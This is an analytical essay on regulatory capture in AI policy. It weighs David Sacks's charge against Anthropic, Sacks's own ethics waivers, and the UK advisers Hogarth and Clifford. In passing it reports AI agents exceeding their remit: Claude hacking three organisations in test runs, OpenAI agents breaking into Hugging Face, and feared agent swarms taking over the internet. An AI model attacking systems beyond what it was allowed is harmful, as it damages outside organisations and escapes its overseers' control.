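When the experts described what capture might lead to, most feared weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Sacks's fear. Only three talked about companies using rules against competitors. One said this was not yet a goal because developers had not managed to commercialise their products, though they have since done so. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered to newcomers when a training run cost a billion dollars. Seventeen interviews cannot measure influence, and the sample left out the companies under suspicion.

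Birhane and colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab counted 249 cases of corporate influence in news coverage, but their count rests heavily on judgement. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to draw up the list of mechanisms, such as lobbying, hiring officials and "hyping technologies". Two people then labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, so they settled the differences by discussion. The results also depended on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters.

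They also recorded the arguments people used to justify corporate influence. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Appeals to the national interest, including the "AI race", were also frequent. Sacks uses all of these arguments. They can be correct, since some rules do stifle innovation, but their use to justify corporate influence shows that resisting regulation can be as self-interested as asking for it.

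Companies can also complain of regulatory capture to stop a rule they dislike. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names this tactic in its title. Wei and colleagues likewise doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture, and cited Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun among their examples.

If Sacks is right that Anthropic's warnings serve the company, we would expect Anthropic to support rules that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, and we would expect its warnings to bring in customers or money. If the founders mean what they say, we would expect them to sometimes make large sacrifices for safety.

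### Who pays for the rules Anthropic supports

SB 53 is poor evidence for Sacks's claim about start-ups. The law's revenue threshold is $500 million a year, which few start-ups come near, and Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei defended the law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central AI regulator, also says that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors.

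A different version of the charge fits SB 53 better. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want laws to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much. Anthropic had already published its safety policy when SB 53 required every large developer to publish one. But OpenAI had a similar policy, so Anthropic's advantage over its main rival was probably small.

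Anthropic has also tried to limit its own obligations. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1. But in 2026 a draft federal bill leaked that Anthropic had given to Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei had long said he preferred one national standard, so the draft was not a reversal. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Critics complained that the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Offering Congress such a bill looks like the kind of capture that Wei and colleagues' experts feared most, and one would not expect it from Sacks's theory, in which Anthropic wants strict rules.

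Sacks's theory is more plausible when applied to the pre-release tests that Amodei began to advocate in 2026. In August Sacks called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture". Waiting for tests would delay Anthropic's own models too, but it could hurt a smaller company more if that company had fewer products to sell in the meantime. The effect would depend heavily on which models had to be tested.

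Whoever runs the tests would also have great power. Sacks said that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He has a point about the wider field, since Anthropic's leaders helped build it and are among its main funders. Even so, in late 2026 METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, while agreeing that the risk was low.

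Both sides have put money into politics. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on elections, which pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The size of a donation is weak evidence of its motive. However, Anthropic was paying to bring in rules that would bind it too, which the super PAC's donors were paying to avoid. A purely selfish company would support such rules only if it expected them to hurt its rivals more.

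### Whether alarm pays

Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold in the first nine months of 2025, but nobody has shown how much of that came from its reputation for caution. Businesses also bought its models because they were good at writing code. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the company used a "veneer of safety" for marketing while neglecting ordinary harms such as chatbot errors.

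Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, described a less direct benefit in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). She said talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. This is agenda-setting, which the experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned most often, and it can work even if the speaker is completely honest.

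However, Anthropic's positions have hurt its standing in Washington. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that the company refused some federal requests to use its models for domestic surveillance, and that Amodei was absent from Trump's dinner for technology executives in September 2025. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that by December he was meeting officials to repair relations. Anthropic later clashed with the Department of War. A company that hoped to capture federal regulators would be unlikely to quarrel with the people who appoint them, though it might hope for more from the states or the next president. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic, said it had deliberately cast itself as an enemy of the administration, and pointed out that the White House had approved the company's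 Claude app for government use.

The timing of Anthropic's warnings has also attracted suspicion. In 2026 the company issued several, often within weeks of raising enormous sums.

| 2026 | Money | Warnings and safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Amodei publishes a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers |
| February | Raises $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion | Drops its promise to pause |
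| May | Raises $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion | |
| June | Files confidentially to go public | Suggests slowing or suspending AI development |
| September | | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down |
| November | Sells $81 billion of shares, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion | Delays training its next model, 11 days after the sale |

The dates are a weak test, because with this many events some were bound to fall close together. Critics can also find either order suspicious, since a warning before a share sale looks like advertising and one after it looks like bad news held back. The November delay is the most awkward case, because people who bought shares on the first day learned only afterwards that the next model would be late. In September Sacks went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political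 ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). That would have been an odd way to promote Anthropic, because Coxon accused it of acting irresponsibly.

Anthropic's handling of its own accidents is more revealing, and it suggests a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks described. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. A company that wanted to spread fear could have presented this as proof of its warnings, but Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the model had bad goals, a claim it later withdrew. The company was reassuring about its own product even though its founders were alarmed about AI in general.

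### The proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote in an essay that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves AI models. He was thinking of incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could be able to take over the entire internet. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes the essay.

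Amodei had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023. He explained that current models, unlike those of 2023, could act coherently as agents and carry out serious cyberattacks, and that their failures gave researchers far more to study. According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei also thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent the time on safety.

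Anthropic adopted one part of the plan immediately. It promised outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety measures, report incidents and test models during training. Amodei also wanted companies to agree on common safety standards, with some help from government.

Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path, which he linked to his own plan for an industry standards body. Rivals would be unlikely to support a scheme that favoured Anthropic over them, so their support counts against the simplest version of the capture charge. But they all run large labs. A joint slowdown could spare them an expensive race, and common standards could make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

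Sacks had a good answer to this. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that they had a duopoly at the frontier and so needed no one's permission, and that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. Slowing down would earn them goodwill, he argued. If they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports this test. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) includes more of the post, in which he also told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an exemption from antitrust law.

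Sacks was unusually fair in saying in advance what would change his mind, but he made the choice sound easier than it was. A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead, and two competitors that agree to slow down together could face an antitrust case. Sacks accepted that competition was a problem when the competitor was China. The day after his post, he said in a television interview that China would "race ahead" if America paused, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

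Anthropic met the test in part on 30 November, when Amodei said in an essay that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. At that rate, even stopping completely for six weeks in every twelve would only return Anthropic to its 2025 pace. The delay was a real but small sacrifice. Amodei also asked for government agencies or licensed organisations to run mandatory tests, with power to block models whose safety had not kept up. This was close to the licence that Altman had requested in 2023 and then abandoned.

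### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people have signed, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that some signatories want AI to advance faster and others more slowly.

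The statement accused Anthropic of cultivating a responsible image while racing towards superintelligence, weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. Anthropic has warned the public that this could make it harder for people to keep control. Yet in its filing for the share sale, it presented the same development to investors as an advantage, saying that each version of Claude could help build the next in a "virtuous cycle" that would strengthen its lead. Both the warning and the claim to investors may be true.

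Sacks and the center both accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit, but they agree on little else. Sacks thinks the company exaggerates the danger of AI to get strict rules. The center thinks the danger is real, that Anthropic is making it worse, and that the company has tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Evidence for one accusation is often evidence against the other, so the two don't support each other.

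The critics had interests as well. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, had co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had advised it. But the center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* says that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety work, which discourages researchers from criticising the company. That may be overstated, but if it is even half right, safety researchers who signed were taking a risk. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This weakens the idea that they are motivated by money, but it also means that many more of their potential critics may soon depend on their donations.

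Amodei gave Anthropic's fullest answer to this kind of criticism in October, replying to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation who had asked what the company really stood for. Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made, including supporting SB 53, delaying the release of its Mythos model, blocking biology questions so aggressively that it annoyed customers, and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He added that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each one. The blog thezvi agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but said that circumstances had forced several of them.

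The list is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic cares only about money, but it does not answer the charge that the company is racing. On that charge, Anthropic still relies on its founders' original argument that someone less careful would otherwise lead. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Since the company dropped its promise to pause, outsiders have had to trust it to recognise when it should stop.

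### Sincerity, truth and policy

People on all sides of this debate tend to treat three questions as one: whether Anthropic's founders believe their warnings, whether the warnings are true, and whether the rules the founders want are good.

Anthropic's founders probably do believe their warnings. Amodei and Clark wrote about the burning boat more than four years before they had Anthropic to promote. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's head of alignment science said publicly that the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade was over 10%. It would be strange for a senior employee to say this just before a share sale if nobody at the company believed it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The same article quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator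 on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but called the company hypocritical because its example makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

Sincere people can still be wrong. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* points out that the labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so their staff may know about dangers that outsiders do not. It also describes employees who spend their evenings and weekends discussing AI with people as absorbed in it as they are, which can make them too certain. The break-ins of 2026 showed that agents can attack systems nobody told them to attack, but not that agents could take over the internet. Amodei's forecast about that can be checked by September 2027. Sacks has slightly changed his view of the facts. In June 2026 he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", though he still saw very little evidence of an imminent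 catastrophe, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

An accurate warning can still lead to a bad rule. Mandatory testing could be worth having even if Anthropic profited from it, but not if the testers depended on Anthropic for money or jobs. Wei and colleagues recommend funding independent of industry where companies influence the private bodies that check them. A law could require tests and have the government choose and pay the testers. That would address much of Sacks's complaint about METR and work equally well whether or not Anthropic's founders were sincere.

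## David Sacks and the investors who advised the White House

David Sacks was both a White House adviser on AI and a partner in a venture capital firm when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. Unlike Altman and Amodei, who had to persuade officials, he could help write policy. American law normally makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but Sacks could do so legally because he had a special appointment and two ethics waivers.

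### From PayPal to the White House

Sacks met the investor Peter Thiel at Stanford and later worked with him and Elon Musk at the start-up that became PayPal. After eBay bought PayPal for $1.5 billion in 2002, the three men backed each other's companies, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Sacks invested in Musk's SpaceX and Thiel's Palantir, and Thiel invested in Yammer, a workplace messaging company that Sacks sold to Microsoft for $1.2 billion. In 2017 Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which has invested in hundreds of start-ups. In 2020 he and three other investors started the podcast *All-In*.

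Sacks learned through his career how technology companies start, grow and get sold. He also helped found Glue, a work chat app that uses AI, but he had not trained frontier models. In Collins and Evans's terms, he probably had interactional expertise in AI research and contributory expertise in building software businesses.

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Sacks said that Donald Trump had "disqualified himself" from national office. But in 2024 he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. That December Trump named him "AI and crypto czar", a new post that did not require Senate confirmation. Within days, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how far his business interests would shape policy, in *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024).

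Sacks had agreed to serve only if he could stay at Craft. He wrote on X that he would spend half his time guiding policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge". This was a reasonable argument for a part-time post, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. But the arrangement also meant he would keep working with people who had a lot to gain from his advice to the White House.

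### How a special government employee keeps a private job

Congress created the category of special government employee so that agencies could borrow outside experts for short periods. These employees may serve at most 130 days in any 365-day period and, unlike regular officials, can take a private salary for government work. Sacks took no pay from the government and remained a partner at Craft.

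A working year has about 260 days, so the half-and-half split that Sacks described would have used up his whole allowance. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) released in September, eight members of Congress asked how many days he had served. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. The White House said it counted only the days on which he did the job. Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch, any day with more than trivial work counts, and the members of Congress asked whether he had answered official emails from California. They had no evidence that he had gone over the limit, and there was no public record of his days to check.

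The conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of the federal criminal code, also applies to special government employees. It forbids them to participate personally and substantially in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. An adviser who owns shares in an AI company can therefore sell them, stay out of decisions that affect their value (recusal), or ask for a waiver. The White House said that Sacks recused himself from such decisions until he had sold the relevant asset or received a waiver for it.

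To grant a waiver, the official who appointed the employee must find that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. The official consults the Office of Government Ethics but does not have to follow its advice. The White House, which employed Sacks and wanted his help, also decided whether his investments were a problem. Trump had fired the ethics office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

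### What the two waivers allowed

The first waiver, an 11-page memo dated 5 March 2025, let Sacks work on "particular matters of general applicability" concerning digital assets. In government ethics law, that phrase covers measures that affect a whole industry, such as a regulation on cryptocurrency exchanges, but not matters that involve only specific parties, such as a contract with one company. A second waiver, which the White House posted in June, covered his interests in AI.

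Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted the reasoning behind the crypto waiver in a letter the committee posted in May (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House acknowledged that Sacks's work could change the value of his investments, but decided that they were "not so substantial" as to matter because his private stakes in digital asset companies made up less than 3.8% of his total investment assets.

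Measuring the stakes as a share of Sacks's assets makes some sense, because $10,000 would tempt most people more than it would tempt a billionaire, but it also lets richer advisers keep larger stakes. Fortune (2025) cited an estimate that his net worth was $2 billion. If his investment assets were close to that figure, 3.8% of them could be as much as $76 million. Warren asked the ethics office for Sacks's total assets and his financial disclosure form, which was not public at the time, so that people could check the percentage.

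In the AI waiver, the White House listed 11 of Sacks's holdings as AI interests and classed hundreds of others as software or hardware. It wrote that many of the software companies did not use AI in their core business "in any material way", but that "many of them are likely to at some point in the future". That admission weakens the case for the waiver, because the government was setting AI policy for that future.

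| | Sold, or in the process of selling | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto | Over $200 million with Craft, at least $85 million of it his own | 20 investments |
| AI | Stakes in companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI | At least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI |

Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that the crypto Sacks and Craft sold included Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. According to Axios (2025), the AI sales covered companies that build foundational models or run the largest data centres. Journalists at The New York Times counted Sacks's remaining investments from his public filings, which listed 708 technology investments in all.

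The White House said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise a conflict. Both that figure and the newspaper's count of 449 remaining investments could be correct, because the newspaper included every company that advertised AI products, even the 438 that the White House had classed as software or hardware. Forty-one of the companies had "AI" in their names, so the official labels were too narrow. But the newspaper's definition was broad, since many software companies advertised some AI feature by 2025, and its count ignored the size of each stake.

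The filings omit the value of his remaining stakes, which would help settle the matter. They also omit when he sold his other assets, so an outsider can't tell whether he made a profit or a loss while in government.

### A conflict of interest or bad judgement

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers". She told NPR that they lacked a rigorous analysis of whether the public would benefit, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance" (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). She had earlier described the crypto waiver as "graft", according to Loizos's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (2025).

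The comparison to a pardon is accurate, but it applies to every waiver under section 208, since a waiver permits something that would otherwise be a crime. Her criticism of the analysis is stronger, because the White House waived conflicts across two whole industries for the person shaping policy on both, and its own lawyers expected many of his companies to move into AI. She also said that the waivers "were aimed at enabling Sacks to profit", but the public parts of the waivers do not establish that motive.

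Sacks answered on his podcast that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His spokeswoman said the office had decided which types of AI company he should sell and which he could keep. Warren had pointed out in May that the crypto waiver recorded that the White House had consulted the office, but not what the office had advised.

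Sacks may well have lost money, since someone who sells a stake in a private company gives up its future growth and may have to accept a low price. But those losses don't affect what he could gain from the shares he kept. An official could be poorer overall for having served and still have a financial reason to prefer one rule to another.

Fortune's essay defended the arrangement by asking whether Washington could have "competence without conflict". It recalled the 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. It then asked whether readers would rather have someone like Hatch or someone like Sacks shape AI policy. The example shows why governments need people who understand the industry, but it leaves out other candidates, such as a full-time official who has sold all their investments or a researcher who never held shares.

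Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in his first term, had criticised Sacks's conflicts of interest to The New York Times, but he told NPR that "my bigger problem is his judgment". Bannon thought Sacks cared about the technology industry's dominance and gave no thought to public safety. He said opening a nail salon in Washington involved ten times more regulation than building one of the most dangerous technologies ever invented.

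Bannon's complaint would still apply if Sacks had sold every share he owned. A venture capitalist makes money from a few big successes and can lose no more than he invested in each failure. Someone who has done this for years may come to think that governments should also take more risks, although the public would bear the losses if AI went badly wrong. This would be a form of knowledge bias, and ethics law has no remedy for it. Bannon was competing with Sacks for influence over Trump, which gave him a reason to question Sacks's judgement publicly. But he had also called for a pause in efforts to build superintelligence, so his concern about safety went beyond Sacks.

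### Chips and the order against state laws

Sacks helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, which Trump presented in July 2025 at an event in Washington. Sacks had wanted *All-In* to be the event's only host. The podcast had offered sponsors access to a private reception and other events for $1 million each, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a second host. Sacks's spokeswoman said that the reception never took place and that the podcast lost money on the event.

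He also worked to loosen restrictions on foreign sales of AI chips. In May he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 chips, mostly made by Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion, but some White House officials feared China would get access to the chips. At a meeting in July, Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Trump that the ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China was helping its Chinese rival Huawei, and Trump lifted the ban before the meeting ended.

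Sacks's spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal, and that he had formed his opinions by talking to many people. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group that campaigns against corporate influence, counters that he held investments in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Neither claim is detailed enough to check. Sacks and Huang met only after Sacks joined the government, but they became close within months and made the same arguments. This looks more like what von Knebel calls cultural capture than like an adviser enriching himself.

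Sacks's main work on regulation was the executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025. In it, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered "onerous", and told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with such laws. States had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of them about deepfakes or transparency. Sacks wanted "a single federal or national framework", and argued that the states' rules would slow innovation and let China get ahead.

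OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure for months. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, called 50 different sets of state rules "a startup killer". Sacks had proposed the idea several times before Trump accepted it. The Senate had already rejected a ban on state AI laws that year.

Andreessen's argument is awkward for Sacks's defence. If state laws kill start-ups, removing those laws financially benefits anyone with stakes in hundreds of start-ups. It is hard to believe both that the order was good for the country and that it made no difference to Sacks's portfolio. The benefit to any one company might have been small, though, since a law such as SB 53 applies only to very large developers.

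*Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), a column in BusinessWorld, accused the administration of treating China as a threat only until technology companies wanted to sell to it. Sacks argued that China would become more dangerous if it built its own chip industry than if it relied on American suppliers. On both chip sales to China and abolishing state AI laws, he took the position that suited the companies lobbying him, though someone could sincerely hold both views.

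It is difficult to say how much Sacks's investments mattered. Before he took office, he had often argued that AI companies should have more freedom. His opinions, friends and remaining holdings all made his support for the order predictable, so that support is weak evidence of which one influenced him. A decision that hurt his portfolio would have been more informative, but none of the reporting on him describes one.

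The order had less effect than either side suggested. A president can't repeal a state law, so the administration needed the courts or Congress to do it. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for national legislation that would override some state laws. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), describes the framework as short on details. New York and Illinois still enacted frontier safety laws.

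### The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

On 26 March 2026, Sacks said that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he was stepping down as AI czar (Bose, 2026, Reuters). He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts, with Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. An unnamed White House adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would also keep his old duties (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*). But later news reports called him the former czar, which supports Reuters's account.

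Trump had named the council's first 13 members the day before. Only one, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. In his first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists. The other seven came from companies, where five ran research or technology and only two were chief executives. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found a similar mix of academics and technical leaders under every president since Bill Clinton.

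Most of the new members were current or former chief executives. They included Huang, Zuckerberg, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Andreessen, whose firm had lobbied for the December order. David Friedberg, one of Sacks's co-hosts on *All-In*, also joined. Trump could appoint up to 24 people, and the White House promised more members soon, but the Revolving Door Project still counted 13 in July.

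Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that what the members "lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest". She noted that nearly all of them had a direct financial stake in the policies they would discuss. Under Joe Biden, 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*.

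Executives know what it costs to build a data centre or comply with a rule, so a council advising on AI should hear from them. But 12 people from industry may share assumptions that none of them questions, and one physicist probably can't supply all the advice that labour economists, doctors and safety researchers would have given the president. The council can only make recommendations, although its members gain access to the people who decide.

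Sacks's most visible intervention came after he had left the post that required the waivers. In May 2026 Trump abruptly postponed an executive order on advanced AI that he had been about to sign. Sacks had relayed the industry's objections, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, credited the postponement to several wealthy technologists and noted that much of Trump's own movement wanted AI regulation. On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), it asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any mandatory licence.

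His influence had limits. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sacks was stepping back from daily work and that Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon Valley adviser, was about to leave. Power was passing to a broader group that included the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. That month the government made Anthropic suspend access to its best models and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Sacks objected in public, which suggests he may not have been winning the argument in private. He wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to favour innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

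He held the same position in September, after break-ins by AI agents had alarmed many people. He told CBS that developers were responsible for making their technology safe, and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser.

### Other routes between industry and government

Paul Christiano came to government from AI safety research rather than investing, and his job was narrower. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In April 2024, under Biden, he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, where he was to design and run tests of frontier models. To take the post, he stepped down as one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board.

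Christiano's knowledge suited the job, because designing a test for a dangerous ability is technical work that few people outside the labs and the groups around them could do. Sacks's knowledge of start-ups was less directly relevant to whether states should regulate AI, which is partly a question about law and the public's tolerance for risk. But Christiano also had strong opinions. Someone who thinks the danger of AI takeover is exaggerated could make Bannon's complaint in reverse and object to Christiano's judgement, regardless of what he owned. Christiano moved from OpenAI to government and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

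Dean Ball instead moved from government to industry. He worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, where he helped draft the AI Action Plan, and joined OpenAI in 2026. He had no job at OpenAI to disclose when he worked on the plan, but his later move raises the question, as Cuéllar's move to Anthropic does, of whether the prospect of a job influenced his advice. This is less likely because Ball already favoured light regulation. His earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued against a central AI regulator. A lab may still prefer to hire officials who already agree with it, which could reward such views without changing anyone's mind.

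Democrats have made the same move. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior Biden administration staff who later worked for the AI industry, at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The researchers searched for former officials at AI companies and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records.

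The total depends on a wide definition of the industry, which includes AI labs, chip makers, defence companies, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that back AI start-ups. The researchers also looked only for people who had joined such organisations. Without knowing how many senior officials left government and where the rest went, a reader can't tell whether AI companies hired an unusual share. The group acknowledges that some officials may have had little choice about leaving, because the Trump administration cut the civil service heavily.

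The list is better evidence of a revolving door under both parties than of any effect on decisions made by Biden's officials. Many of them left office before anyone could know which AI rules the next government would adopt. The group worries more about their return, because it expects a future Democratic administration to appoint many of the same people. They would arrive with recent knowledge of the companies, and perhaps with shares in them, and would face the choice Sacks faced between selling, stepping aside and asking for a waiver.

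## Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth: technology founders in the British government

British governments have also brought in technology investors to advise on AI. British officials agreed conditions with each adviser and published them, whereas the White House gave Sacks ethics waivers. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI safety body, had to sell his shares in several AI companies. Matt Clifford, who worked on AI for two prime ministers, kept most of his shares but could not trade them freely. These conditions were fairly good at limiting conflicts of interest from the two men's investments, but did much less to limit any from Clifford's next job, at Anthropic.

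### Hogarth's essay and the taskforce

Hogarth founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and began co-writing an annual report on the state of AI in 2018. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI", his term for a superhuman general intelligence. Longreads (2023) quotes his fear that it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He was angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone "without democratic oversight", but according to Futurism he admitted that he belonged to the same community, having invested in more than 50 AI start-ups.

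Hogarth (2023) disclosed in the essay that he owned a few shares in Anthropic. He gave the company credit for having 42% of its team working on alignment (making AI do what people intend) in 2021, but thought it was in the same race as OpenAI and DeepMind. He said he would no longer invest in companies that added to the race. He wanted significant regulation and a plan to turn the labs into something like Cern, the physics laboratory that European governments jointly fund. He also urged governments to question lab leaders under oath about their timelines and the security problems they had found, and to have independent experts cross-examine them.

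The proposals in Hogarth's essay would probably have made his Anthropic shares less valuable, so he was partly arguing against his own financial interest. But he also planned to keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety, which public alarm could help. He had seen many companies' plans but had not trained frontier models himself, so he was better placed to describe the AI race than to predict how it would end.

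Later that month Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce was originally meant to speed up Britain's own work on foundation models, which are general-purpose systems such as the ones behind ChatGPT (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). By 18 June, when the government named Hogarth as chair, safety research had become the taskforce's priority. He would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and prepare for a global summit on AI safety that autumn (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

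Hogarth's essay may have helped to change the taskforce's direction, but other insiders were also in a position to do so. Sunak had met Dario Amodei and other AI executives on 24 May, and AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

In September 2023, Hogarth testified to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee as chair of what had become the Frontier AI Taskforce (*Large language models*, 2023). In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed body of its kind, as Thian notes in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other countries asked to learn from the institute's work, according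 to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

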